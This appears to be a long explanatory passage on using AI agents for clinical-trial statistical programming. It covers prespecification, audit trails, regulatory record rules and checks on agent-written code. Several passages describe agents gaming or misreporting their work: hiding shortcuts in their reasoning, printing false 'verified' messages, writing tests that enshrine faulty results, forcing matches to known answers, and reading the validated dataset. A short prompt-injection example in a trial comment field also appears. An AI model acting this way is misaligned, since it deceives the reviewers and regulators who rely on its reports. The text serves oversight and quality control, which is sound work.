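Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem through prespecification, in which the sponsor fixes the analysis before anyone can see which choice would favour the drug. The main guideline is E9, on statistical principles for clinical trials, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common rules. The version published by the FDA sets the usual limit on the chance of a false positive at 5%, with adjustment for multiple tests. For trials with planned early looks at the data, it calls for the methods to be fully specified before information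 on outcomes and treatment assignments is available.

E9 also covers the details that a SAP has to settle. ECRIN's *ICH Statistical Principles for clinical trials E9*, a summary from a European clinical research network, lists among them the choice of patients to analyse, missing values, outliers and derived variables. The sponsor has to document any departure from the plan. The European Medicines Agency publishes the guideline and its later addendum as *ICH E9 statistical principles for clinical trials*.

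That addendum, E9(R1), deals with a disagreement that arises before anyone chooses a statistical model. In a migraine trial, for example, some patients will take an extra painkiller. The analysis can use their pain scores as recorded, which measures the effect of the drug as patients use it, or estimate what the scores would have been without the painkiller, which tries to isolate the effect of the drug itself. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can give different numbers because they answer different questions.

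ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) requires the sponsor to choose between such questions when it defines the estimand. The addendum classes taking the painkiller as an intercurrent event, which it distinguishes from missing data. A patient who stops the drug but still attends the clinic has had an intercurrent event, while one who leaves the trial creates missing data. A sponsor that later changes the estimand has to amend the trial protocol, according to *ICH E9 Addendum adopted* from ECA, a European training organisation for drug makers.

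Fixing the estimand does not by itself stop results from varying. Bertran and colleagues fixed one for every dataset and still got widely different answers. Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with a fixed target quantity, and a similar gap between personas remained. The SAP has to settle the remaining analytic choices, so the addendum asks for a method of analysis detailed enough to be "replicated precisely by a third party".

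Prespecification prevents people from choosing a result, but the planned method may still rest on a wrong assumption. So the addendum also requires sensitivity analyses, which estimate the same quantity under different assumptions. If the main analysis assumes that patients who left the trial did about as well as those who stayed, a sensitivity analysis might assume that they did worse.

### A plan with two gaps

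A SAP can look fairly complete and still leave out details the analysis needs. In an invented trial with a fixed estimand, the SAP limits the main analysis to patients with a starting pain score "between 40 and 80" and compares the share in each group whose pain has improved by week 12. It does not specify whether a score of exactly 40 or 80 counts, or how to handle patients with no week-12 score.

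Twenty patients in each group scored exactly 40 or 80. A further 22 patients on the drug and 11 on placebo, some of them among those twenty, have no week-12 score. A programmer could therefore follow the plan in four ways:

| Scores of exactly 40 or 80 | No week-12 score | Improved on drug | Improved on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 87 of 160 (54%) | 75 of 170 (44%) | 0.06 |
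| Left out | Counted as not improved | 87 of 180 (48%) | 75 of 180 (42%) | 0.20 |
| Included | Left out | 99 of 178 (56%) | 82 of 189 (43%) | 0.02 |
| Included | Counted as not improved | 99 of 200 (50%) | 82 of 200 (41%) | 0.09 |

Only one of the four analyses gives a significant result. If the sponsor sees all four and reports the third, it can truthfully say it followed the plan, and a reviewer who reruns the program will get p = 0.02 every time.

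Two sentences in the SAP could fill the two gaps, one defining the limits as "40 ≤ score ≤ 80" and the other counting patients with no week-12 score as not improved. The second rule needs some medical thought, because twice as many of these patients were on the drug. If they left because of side effects, leaving them out of the analysis would make the drug look better than it is.

### Using agents to find the gaps

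People who write a statistical analysis plan (SAP) easily overlook gaps in it because they know what they meant. An agent has only the text to work from, so a sponsor can give a draft SAP to many agents and see where their programs differ. Bertran and colleagues tried something similar with the written method of one human team that had analysed a football dataset. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the team's unwritten choices made little difference. The test used one well-known dataset and doesn't show how well the approach works on a draft SAP.

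For a trial, the sponsor should do this before unblinding, which is when the statisticians learn who received the drug. It could work as follows:

1. The sponsor prepares a copy of the data with dummy treatment assignments.
2. Some 30 agents, running on models from several companies, each write the analysis from the draft SAP alone. Each also lists every decision that the SAP did not settle.
3. An ordinary program compares the number of patients at each step, then the final results.
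4. Where two programs differ, a programmer finds the lines responsible and decides whether the cause is a coding error or a gap in the plan.
5. The statistician fills each gap, and new agents repeat the exercise with the revised plan.

In the pain trial, the statistician would see both gaps at once from the patient counts, since some programs would analyse 400 patients and others 360, 367 or 330. These differences are visible even with dummy treatment assignments, which keep the statistician from seeing which rule would help the drug.

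The statistician shouldn't adopt a choice just because it is the most common. If 25 of 30 agents leave out patients with no week-12 score, they may do so only because it is the easiest option to program.

Agreement among the agents also does not show that the SAP is complete, because they may all fill a gap in the same way, as most of them did with the 184 eyes in the eye-clinic study. It therefore helps to vary the models and instructions, and to search the programs for every `>`, `<`, `>=` and `<=` and check that each comparison is specified in the SAP.

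## Audit trails and the record of an agent's work

Thirty agents can write thirty versions of the headache program in an afternoon. If an FDA statistician asks three years later about the 5.0% figure, the sponsor has to know which version produced it, from which data, and what happened to the other 29. An analysis is transparent if an outsider can work this out from the records, without relying on anyone's memory or on the agent's explanation.

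An agent's work can be transparent in this sense without an explanation of how the model works inside. Interpretability researchers study which computations in an LLM lead to a particular output, but a reviewer can see that `n()` counts rows without knowing why the model wrote it, just as with code from a human programmer. The model's inner workings matter more in run-time use, because when an LLM classifies "pressure behind the eyes" as Headache, no line of code gives the reason. The record can still include the phrase, the model, its instructions and the term it chose, so that a medical coder can judge the choice.

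### The rules for records

Inspectors who check trials for the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judge data by ten principles known as ALCOA++. The first five form the original acronym, ALCOA. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) defines all ten and applies them to every stage of a trial's data, including analysis. The last column below gives one possible meaning of each principle for an agent that writes the headache program.

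| Principle | What the guideline asks for | In the agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The data show which person or system generated them | Logs separate the agent's actions from the programmer's |
| Legible | People can read the data in context, and any encryption or coding is reversible | The sponsor can read the whole log |
| Contemporaneous | A person or system captures the data at the time, with an automatic time stamp | Software logs each command as it runs |
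| Original | The first capture survives, or a certified copy of it | The first program survives as well as the tidied one |
| Accurate | The data represent the observation correctly | The log holds R's own output, not the agent's retelling |
| Complete | The data and their history are enough to reconstruct the event | The log includes failed attempts |
| Consistent | Definitions and procedures stay the same, and checks find contradictions | Times and patient numbers agree across logs |
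| Enduring | The data stay intact for the whole retention period | The sponsor exports the log before the supplier deletes it |
| Available when needed | Reviewers can get at the data readily | An inspector can find the session behind a given table |
| Traceable | Changes are visible, explained where necessary, and do not hide the original | The 15 stays on record after the agent corrects it to 12 |

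In the United States, the main rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997. Its section on systems with controlled access, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of operator actions that create, modify or delete electronic records. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA copy it.

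According to FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024), each audit trail entry must contain the date and time, the individual who made the change, and the old and new values. It should also give the reason if there is one. The audit trail needs to record deliberate actions such as saving or submitting, but not every keystroke. By the same logic, an agent's log could leave out individual tokens but should include every command the agent ran and every file it saved. The FDA doesn't always enforce the audit trail requirement, and it recommends that companies use a documented risk assessment to decide where to apply audit trails.

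These rules mainly cover data that people enter and correct. The audit trail of a trial database might show, for example, that a nurse changed the start date of a headache from 12 March to 14 March. When programmers export the data for analysis, the trail should record the export, but the EMA guideline does not require the exported copy to include the history of changes. Other records have to show what happens to the data after the export.

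The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), covers this later stage. Its principles and first annex took effect in the EU in July 2025. The new section on data governance and the requirements for statistical programming are among the changes that Bregnhøj, in *Data Governance*, describes as a member of the group that wrote it. The full text, EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), asks the sponsor to do the following:

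- ensure the "traceability of data transformations and derivations" during processing and analysis;
- keep the programming records behind the reported results, including records of quality control;
- make outputs "traceable to the statistical software programs", with a date and time, protection against changes, and limits on who can view them;
- document and justify any departure from the planned analysis after unblinding, and describe it in the study report.

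All of this applies whether a person or an agent wrote the program. The guideline's definition of an audit trail covers "actions (manual or automated)".

It is less clear whether the sponsor must also keep the agent trace, the log of a session's instructions, messages, commands, code and outputs. E6(R3) calls for programming records that relate to the reported output, and the FDA can ask for whatever it needs to reconstruct the trial. If people have checked and frozen an agent's program, they can reconstruct the number without the trace. If a model coded the adverse events, people need at least the model's inputs and outputs. It seems sensible to keep the trace in both cases, because text is cheap to store and nobody can recreate a lost session.

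### What the log has to show about an agent

If an agent runs under the programmer's login, every log will record the agent's work under the programmer's name. The EMA guideline calls shared accounts a violation of data integrity. Under the guideline, each account must have a named owner, and human accounts should be "readily distinguishable from machine accounts". An agent should therefore have its own account, with a record of who started each session. If several agents share one machine account, each session also needs its own identifier.

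The log should record the exact model identifier that the supplier returns, with the date and settings, because a supplier can replace the model behind an undated name. It should also record the version of the agent software, because that software adds its own instructions and tools, which may make the same model behave differently in two products.

The programmer's request is usually a small part of what the model receives. The model also receives the software's built-in instructions, the project's instruction files, the SAP, earlier messages and the output of every program it runs. The sponsor should store the exact version of each, because a file such as `AGENTS.md` may change while its name stays the same. Some suppliers may not disclose their built-in instructions, in which case the sponsor should note in the record that they are missing.

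Finding out which files the agent saw can be hard. The trace may show only that the agent ran `explore.R`, even though the script opened six other files. An operating-system log can show all six, which matters if one of them held the second programmer's results.

The attempts that the agent discarded may be worth keeping too, although human programmers don't keep every draft and E6(R3) does not plainly require them to. The case for keeping them is strongest when the agent could see the real treatment assignments, since somebody may have rejected an attempt because they didn't like its result. The agent's summary is not a reliable list of attempts, as the undisclosed rerun in the eye-clinic study showed.

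### A full record for one cell

Because the model plays no part in the final calculation, the headache cell has two histories. One is the run that computed the number, and the other is the session in which the agent wrote the program. An invented record of both might look like this:

```
THE NUMBER
Cell          Table 14.3.1, Headache, drug group: 12 (5.0%)
Computed      2026-11-30 08:15:22 UTC, run 0412, account svc-tables
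Data          adsl.xpt   SHA-256 91b4...e27c
              adae.xpt   SHA-256 5f07...3c18
              from database export 87, 2026-11-27 16:00 UTC
Treatment     real assignments, released 2026-11-28
Program       t_ae.R, commit 7c1e09a, started by run_all.R
Environment   container 3d52...a9f0, R 4.5.1, packages in renv.lock

THE PROGRAM
Session       S-2291, 2026-10-14, 09:02 to 09:19 UTC
Account       agent-stat-07, started by M. Okafor, programmer
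Model         example-model-2026-09-01, reasoning effort high,
              other settings at the supplier's defaults
Software      example-agent 4.3.0
Prompt        "Write the common adverse events table from SAP
              section 9.2."
Instructions  AGENTS.md, SHA-256 c8d1...07be
Could read    SAP 3.0, ADaM specification 2.1, export 71 with
              dummy treatment assignments
Could write   /work/S-2291 only
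Attempts      1  error: TRTEMFL not found
              2  ran; counted rows, 16 in dummy drug group
              3  ran; counted patients, 13 in dummy drug group
Trace         S-2291.jsonl, SHA-256 08fa...61d3

CHECKS AND APPROVAL
Second program   12 of 240, match; agent had no access to it
Clean rerun      12 of 240, match
Altered data     one headache patient removed, 11 as expected
Approved         L. Brandt, trial statistician, 2026-12-01
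```

The long strings are checksums, and the commit identifies the saved version of the code. An inspector can recompute the checksums, fetch that version, run it in the container and see whether it prints 12. If it does, the inspector has reproduced the number without trusting the agent.

The session's record also shows, for example, whether the agent could see the real treatment assignments or the second programmer's work, and when the program changed from counting rows to counting patients. Most of the lines apply to every cell in the table, so ordinary software can fill them in. The agent shouldn't write them, since several are used to check what it did.

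A sponsor could have an equally complete record for a cell that wrongly shows 15 (6.3%). Only the checks at the bottom give any reason to believe that 12 is right, and they are no more reliable than the specification they are based on.

### Four kinds of record

The example combines records from several systems, and each leaves something out.

| Record | Good evidence of | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
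| Audit trail | Who or what changed a data value, when, and from what to what | What happened to the data after export |
| Agent trace | The commands the agent ran, their order, and the output it received | Files that its scripts opened, and work outside the session |
| Version control | The exact text of each saved program and how it changed | Whether anyone ran it, on which data, and unsaved versions |
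| Provenance graph | Which data, program and session a result came from | Any step that nobody recorded |

In Git, the most common version control system, each commit's identifier depends on the saved contents, so nobody can alter an old program without changing the identifier. But users can set the author's name and the date themselves, so the sponsor also needs the server's log or a digital signature to show who saved a program and when.

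A trace needs similar protection. Many agents save it as an ordinary file on a computer where they can edit and delete files. Under the EMA guideline, ordinary users must not be able to switch off an audit trail, and nobody should be able to alter its entries. A trace can meet that standard if a separate system writes it as events happen, to storage that neither the agent nor the programmer can change. The sponsor should test this, because even established trial systems can fall short. *Good Data Governance Practice Updates* (Grandinetti, Rastegar and Fisher, 2024) gives an example from inspections of an audit trail that omitted some types of change, in particular deletions.

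A provenance graph links the other records together. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes these links using entities such as files, activities such as program runs, and agents. In PROV, an "agent" is any person, organisation or software with some responsibility for what happened. Part of the graph for the headache cell would be:

```
cell             wasGeneratedBy      run 0412
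run 0412         used                adae.xpt, adsl.xpt, t_ae.R
t_ae.R           wasGeneratedBy      session S-2291
session S-2291   wasAssociatedWith   agent-stat-07
agent-stat-07    actedOnBehalfOf     M. Okafor
```

An inspector can follow the graph backward from the cell to its data. If a programmer later finds a mistake in `adsl.xpt`, software can follow the links forward and list every table that used the file. The graph does not record whether the steps were correct.

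### Can the agent's reasoning serve as the record?

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act. An agent might write, "The SAP asks for patients, so I will count distinct values of USUBJID." This record may leave out something that affected what the agent did, even though it is in plain language and seems to give the reason for each step. The model generates its reasoning as text, much as it generates its answer.

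Training could even encourage such omissions. If a supplier penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and someone who read only the reasoning could not tell which had happened. A sponsor may not know how a supplier trained its model, so it should not rely on the reasoning as the record of the agent's work.

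The sponsor may not get the model's original reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google hid the detailed reasoning of an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from developers. In *Massive Regression*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, the company describes the summaries available through its programming interface as experimental and mentions an encrypted version of the reasoning that developers can pass back to the model. A summary does not meet the ALCOA requirement that records be original, and an encrypted file that only the supplier can open does not meet the requirement that they be legible. Suppliers' practices change, so a sponsor should find out what its current supplier provides.

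Commands, outputs, file checksums and timestamps are evidence, provided that a system outside the agent's control captured them. The agent's reasoning, code comments, commit messages and final summary are its own account of the work. A reviewer can compare that account with the evidence but should not accept it as a substitute.

Some entries look like evidence at first sight. Suppose that the agent's script contains this line:

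```r
print("All denominators verified")
```

The log will show that R printed those words, but a reviewer has to read the code to see whether it verified anything.

The agent's account of its reasoning is still worth keeping. If it contains a plan to drop three rows so that the count matches the second programmer's 12, the reviewer knows which step to check. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

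Software can keep the evidence of an agent's work separate from the agent's own account of it. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. Before the agent starts, the system fixes which combinations of check results would justify each conclusion. A program separate from the agent then logs every result and blocks any conclusion that the results don't justify. An auditor can compare the conclusion with the rules and the log without having to trust the agent.

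A separate program that blocks an agent's unjustified conclusions was tested on 480 tasks built from public records, including clinical trial registrations and drug recalls. An agent that had the requirements in its instructions reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks without the program and on none with it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, so current agents would probably have a lower rate without the program. With the program, the rate should remain zero for newer models, because the program blocks unjustified conclusions whatever the model does.

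Blocking alone made the agent too cautious to be helpful, and it scored an average of 30.1 out of 100 for justified conclusions. When the system also pointed the agent to useful checks and ran any the agent had skipped, the average rose to 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks.

A sponsor could use the same idea for tables, so that an agent could mark a table "verified" only if the log contained a clean rerun and a matching independent program. Khosravi and Huo state that this ensures only that the required checks took place. They also note that an ordinary script can do the job without an agent when the checks are simple and their location is known. Many checks on trial tables meet these conditions.

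### What the agent may see and change

Under the EMA guideline, users should have the fewest access rights they need, for the shortest time necessary. An agent writing the headache program needs to read a copy of the data and write to one folder, but it does not need a password for the trial database. Removing an agent's permission to change the data is much stronger protection than telling it not to, since an agent may overlook an instruction.

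E6(R3) allows changes to trial data after unblinding only in exceptional circumstances, with the investigator's authorisation and an entry in the audit trail. An agent that corrects a misspelled treatment code while producing a table would break that rule, even if the misspelling is obvious.

Blinding keeps patients, doctors or the sponsor's staff from knowing who received the drug. Hiding the treatment column is not enough to maintain it, because drug levels in patients' blood also show who took the drug, and a laboratory value that the drug strongly affects may too. The sponsor should withhold such data from agents that work for blinded staff, or scramble them in the same way as the treatment assignments.

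The trace can also unblind people. If an agent prepares unblinded tables for the committee that monitors patients' safety during the trial, and prints a few rows to check its work, a blinded programmer who later opens the log will see which patients received the drug. The EMA guideline warns that audit trails can leak this information, and the FDA recommends keeping a record of who opened files that contain unblinding information. The trace of an unblinded session therefore belongs in the same restricted storage as the treatment assignments. An agent that keeps notes between sessions should not carry them from unblinded work to blinded work. If information does leak, EMA's E6(R3) text asks the sponsor to document it and assess the effect on the trial's results.

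Logs can also expose patients' identities. Grandinetti and colleagues describe an inspection of a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for sponsors. The trial database and its audit trail contained every patient's full date of birth, hospital number and home postcode, and staff at both companies could read them. The patients had agreed only to the use of their data under a code number. The corrective actions included running scripts to edit the audit trail. E6(R3) permits such edits only in rare circumstances and requires a log of them.

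An agent can create the same problem by printing the first ten rows of a dataset. Those rows go into the trace and, if the model runs on a supplier's servers, to the supplier. The EMA guideline notes that sending personal data outside the EU requires a legal basis under data protection law, and this can apply to coded data as well as names.

Using the agent only to write the program avoids much of this. The agent can write the headache program from the SAP, the list of variables and a small set of artificial patients, and the sponsor can then run the program on the real data without the model. However, artificial data may lack the half-remembered dates and duplicate records that cause trouble in real data. Programmers can add such cases by hand, but only the ones they think of.

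The last risk is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in its data as if it were an instruction. This can happen because an LLM receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. A comment field in a trial dataset could contain "exclude this patient from all analyses", perhaps as a note between colleagues. An agent might add the exclusion to its program, whereas a human programmer would ask what the note meant. Someone could also plant such text deliberately, for example in the documentation of a software package that the agent looks up.

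The sponsor can limit the damage by leaving free-text fields out of the agent's copy of the data when the table doesn't need them, and by blocking internet access during the session. A reviewer should also trace every exclusion in the program back to the SAP. Restricting the agent's permissions is more dependable than telling it to ignore suspicious text, because a hidden instruction can't make the agent alter a file it has no permission to write.

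## Checking code that an agent has written

Even a complete record of an agent's work doesn't show that its program is right, so somebody has to check the program as well. The possible checks range from running it, which takes seconds, to reading every line against the SAP. They are listed here roughly in order of strength:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Misspelled variables, missing files and packages | Every silent error |
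| Data checks | Lost or duplicated patients, impossible values | Wrong results that look normal |
| Unit tests | Mistakes in cases that somebody thought to test | All other cases |
| Invariants | Numbers that contradict each other | Numbers that are all wrong in the same way |
| Simulated data | Reversed codes, an unsuitable model | Problems that the simulation leaves out |
| Independent reprogramming | Mistakes that only one programmer made | Mistakes that both made, errors in the specification |
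| Line-by-line review | Departures from the SAP, even if they don't change today's result | Anything the reviewer overlooks, faults in the data |

None of these checks can show that the SAP specifies the right analysis. The weaker checks are still needed alongside the stronger ones, because someone can read a correct program line by line without learning that the data file lists ten patients twice.

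### A repair step that waits for a crash

Some agent systems check their code mainly by running it. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) describes one such system from the MD Anderson Cancer Center. The system helps researchers judge whether an early measurement, such as a blood test, can stand in for a later outcome, such as survival, and for which patients.

One LLM acts as both programmer and inspector. As programmer, it writes R code to clean the data, and the system runs the code. If R reports an error, the LLM acts as inspector: it reads the code and the error message and suggests a correction. It then rewrites the code as programmer. The cycle repeats until the code runs without an error or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

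This procedure cannot catch silent errors, such as counting rows instead of patients, because inspection starts only after a crash. A more capable inspector or a higher limit on attempts would not change this. The programmer and inspector also share one conversation. Li and Wei chose this because the history helps the inspector diagnose crashes, but if the programmer had misread the request, an inspector would start from the same misreading.

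SurroPilot's inspector also confirms that each variable the LLM chooses for the analysis exists in the dataset, but this check doesn't detect whether the LLM left out a variable that the analysis needs. Li and Wei ran the system 100 times on data from an HIV trial. With GPT-5.4, it found the same patient subgroup as the experts' analysis in 92 runs. GPT-5.4 also chose each of the two variables that the experts considered essential in 92 runs, so the other eight runs probably failed because both variables were missing. Such an omission produces no error message. With GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model, the system matched the experts in only 42 runs. SurroPilot asks the user to confirm the variables before the analysis, and a user who knows the disease might notice that one is missing.

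A wrong answer can also trigger a repair step, if the correct answer is known. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code to recreate the tables in a published article. An LLM scores the match between the new and published tables from 0 to 100, and the system revises any program that scores below 95. It therefore responds to a wrong sample size as well as to a crash. However, the system can see the published numbers while it revises the code, so it could force a match. A new trial has no published tables, so the correct answers have to come from another source.

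### Checks that use a known answer

The simplest known answers are counts. If the dosing records show that 240 patients took the drug, the program can stop if its safety population is any other size. This catches a faulty merge that drops some patients or lists them twice. It doesn't catch the headache mistake, because 12 and 15 are both plausible among 240 patients. The expected number has to come from outside the program. If an agent runs its code, gets 5,794 eyes and then adds a check for 5,794 eyes, the check doesn't show that the number is right.

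A unit test runs one piece of the program on a tiny made-up dataset for which a person can work out the answer. In this one, patient A has two headaches after the first dose and patient B has one before it, so the count should be 1:

```r
test_that("a patient with two headaches counts once", {
  ae <- data.frame(USUBJID = c("A", "A", "B"),
                   TRTEMFL = c("Y", "Y", ""))
  expect_equal(count_patients(ae), 1)
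})
```

If the test data contain one patient with two headaches, a program that counts rows instead of patients returns 2 and fails the test. This test takes very little effort, but it catches the mistake only because somebody thought of that case. Headaches on the day of the first dose and headaches with incomplete dates each need their own test.

An invariant is a relationship that must hold whatever the data are. For example, the number of men with headaches plus the number of women with headaches must equal the total number of patients with headaches. A program can pass this check and still be wrong. If it counts rows instead of patients, it might find 9 headaches in men and 6 in women, which add up to its incorrect total of 15. The check catches this error only if the program counts rows in one place and patients in another. Writing invariants also requires some knowledge of the data.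 The number of patients with headache and the number with nausea needn't add up to the number with either, because some patients have both.

Checking some invariants requires running the program twice. Shuffling the rows of the data should not change the results. Swapping the treatment labels should turn a hazard ratio of 0.70 into 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.43.

Simulated data can test a whole analysis. A statistician creates artificial patients with a true hazard ratio of, say, 0.70, and the agent's program should recover it. One mistake that this catches involves patients who leave the trial before the event of interest, such as death. ADaM gives them a 1 in the variable `CNSR` and gives patients who had the event a 0. R's standard survival function expects the opposite:

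```r
Surv(AVAL, CNSR)         # wrong: treats dropouts as deaths
Surv(AVAL, CNSR == 0)    # right
```

Both lines run without error. If patients drop out at the same rate in both groups, the wrong line gives a hazard ratio of about 1.0 instead of 0.70, so the drug appears to have no effect.

The simulated trial should be large. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is roughly 2 ÷ √(number of events). If the true hazard ratio is 0.70 and there are 400 events, a correct program would usually return an estimate between 0.58 and 0.85, so a modest error would go unnoticed. With 10,000 events, the range narrows to between 0.67 and 0.73.

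A simulation tests a program only on the cases its author included. If every simulated patient has complete dates, the test can't show how the program handles a headache recorded only as starting "in March". If one agent writes both the simulation and the analysis, it may build the same misreading into both.

### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

The same problem affects unit tests. An agent that has just written a program to count headaches may also write a test in which patient A's two headaches should give 2, and the program then passes.

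Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five LLMs solve standard Python exercises. They kept only the programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, and favoured faults that were hard to expose. The models then wrote tests for these programs. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. When the model started afresh with only the task description, its tests detected about 25%.

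Models made little use of the description when they were also given the code. They detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults with both than with the code alone. Asking the model to reason first, or to question its own tests afterwards, did not fix this.

Writing more tests did not help either. With one self-checking method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Thoroughness is usually measured by coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run. For every model, coverage was above 95% both for tests written from the description alone and for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. A sponsor should therefore not take high coverage as a sign that an agent's tests are good.

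The difference probably lies in the expected answers. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the fault less often than the others but detected it more often. Tests written after the code seem to trigger the fault but record the faulty result as the expected answer. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When models wrote tests from faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one. This figure is a share of tests, not faults, so it isn't comparable with the 14%. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also describes wrong expected answers as a central unsolved problem.

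Even the tests written from the description missed three-quarters of these difficult faults. For a trial, it would be better to have a fresh session propose test cases from the SAP before any code exists, and to have a statistician work out the expected answers, which takes a few minutes for a handful of made-up patients.

### Double programming when the programmers are agents

Double programming checks two programs against each other, so it doesn't need a known answer. *Does SDTM Validation Really Require Double Programming?* (Gupta and Stofsel, 2025) describes its purpose as getting two independent interpretations of the same specification. Gupta and Stofsel think the practice may be outdated for SDTM datasets, though Stofsel heads a software vendor and has an interest in the answer. Agents make writing a second program much less work, but the second interpretation may no longer be independent.

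How much this matters depends on how often the checker repeats the author's errors. Suppose that the author makes an error in 5% of programs. When that happens, the checker makes the same error with probability c. The share of programs with an error that the comparison misses is then

missed errors = 5% × c

| c | Programs with a missed error | Chance of at least one in 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
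| 5% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 72% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 100% | 5% | 99% |

The last column assumes that errors in different programs are unrelated. If the checker also errs in 5% of programs, a c of 5% means that the checker is no more likely to be wrong when the author is wrong. Two truly independent programmers would do a little better, because they would often make different errors, which the comparison would reveal. When c is 100%, the second program is effectively a copy of the first.

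Better agents don't necessarily solve this. Suppose a new agent errs in only 1% of programs. Most of its remaining errors may be ones that the specification makes likely, and a second session with the same agent would probably repeat many of them. If the second session repeats half of them (c = 50%), the pair misses errors in 0.5% of programs. That is twice the rate for two programmers who each err in 5% of programs but repeat only 5% of each other's errors (c = 5%).

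The calculation leaves out errors in the specification, which both programs will reproduce. It also assumes that someone resolves every mismatch correctly. If the two programmers agree on the wrong version, the error remains.

### How often models make the same mistake

Human programmers make the same mistakes as each other too. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same missile-defence specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

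In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 test cases. The researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

Although all 48 programs had passed the same tests, 21 failed on at least one of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Most of the shared failures involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle enclosing them is sometimes smaller. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the agents.

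The study's counts of matching pairs give a rough value for c. If the author wrote one of the 21 faulty programs and the checker wrote any of the other 47, there is about a 25% chance that both fail on exactly the same inputs. The same counts show which differences helped:

| Pairs of programs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|
| From the same agent product | 15% |
| From different agent products | 10% |
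| In the same language | 11% |
| In different languages | 11% |

Changing the agent helped somewhat, but changing the language hardly helped. The 25% figure comes from a single specification in which one mistake was very common, so the figure for a clinical table could be far higher or lower.

Using several programs still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote on each answer, the average fell to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Most of the remaining failures came from the shared mistake, which a vote can't remove when two of the three programs make it.

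Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a broader set of tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Groups of five programs then voted on each answer. The researchers compared the resulting gain in reliability with the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently:

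| Programs in the group | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 24% |
| All in the same language | 37% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 42% |
| Mixed | 44% |

Here too, using different models helped most, but even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as values at the limits of the allowed range. This fits the eye-clinic study, in which repeated runs excluded the same 184 eyes because of a strict inequality.

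The models in this study were mostly small or old, and it is unclear whether the strongest current models share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. The latter result came partly from multiple-choice questions rather than code. Models from the same developer also shared more errors.

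### Making the second program more independent

Improving the specification may be the most useful step. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of their specification. With a clearer one, the author should make fewer errors and the checker should be less likely to repeat them.

Hiding the first program and its results from the checker prevents cheating. It should also lower c, because models that saw faulty code tended to accept what it did. Using a model from another developer should also help. Switching from R to SAS may expose differences between the software packages but probably won't prevent a shared misreading.

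A human second programmer should lower c further, because a person can ask the statistician what "between 40 and 80" means, whereas an agent might just pick an interpretation. But none of these studies compared agents' errors with people's on the same task, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit would shrink if the human programmer asked the same model for help.

*Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) presents a design with several of these precautions. Yan and Zhang work at Merck & Co. but give their own views. One Claude session writes the production program. A second session, with separate login details and no access to the first one's work, writes the checking program. Before it writes any code, the second session lists how it will derive each variable and flags whatever the specification leaves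 open. A human programmer then reviews the list.

Yan and Zhang tested only the checking half, comparing its datasets with validated ones from a public example trial with 254 patients. Five datasets took about 84 minutes, more than half of which was human review. They did not time the same work done by hand, but estimated it would take three to five days.

On average, variables matched the validated versions in 97.1% to 100% of records, depending on the dataset. The output also passed all 13 of the study's invariants, including one requiring the change from baseline to equal the current score minus the baseline score. But in one dataset, the variable that assigns each score to a study visit matched in only 90.9% of records. The invariant did not detect this because the subtraction can be correct even when the program assigns the score to the wrong visit.

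An automated code review produced 207 findings, most of them about style, such as overlong functions. The one serious finding was that the agent's program read the validated dataset to determine which small clinics to combine, because the specification left this out. In double programming, this would be copying the answer. Yan and Zhang expect the separation between sessions to prevent it in real use, but their test lacked that separation.

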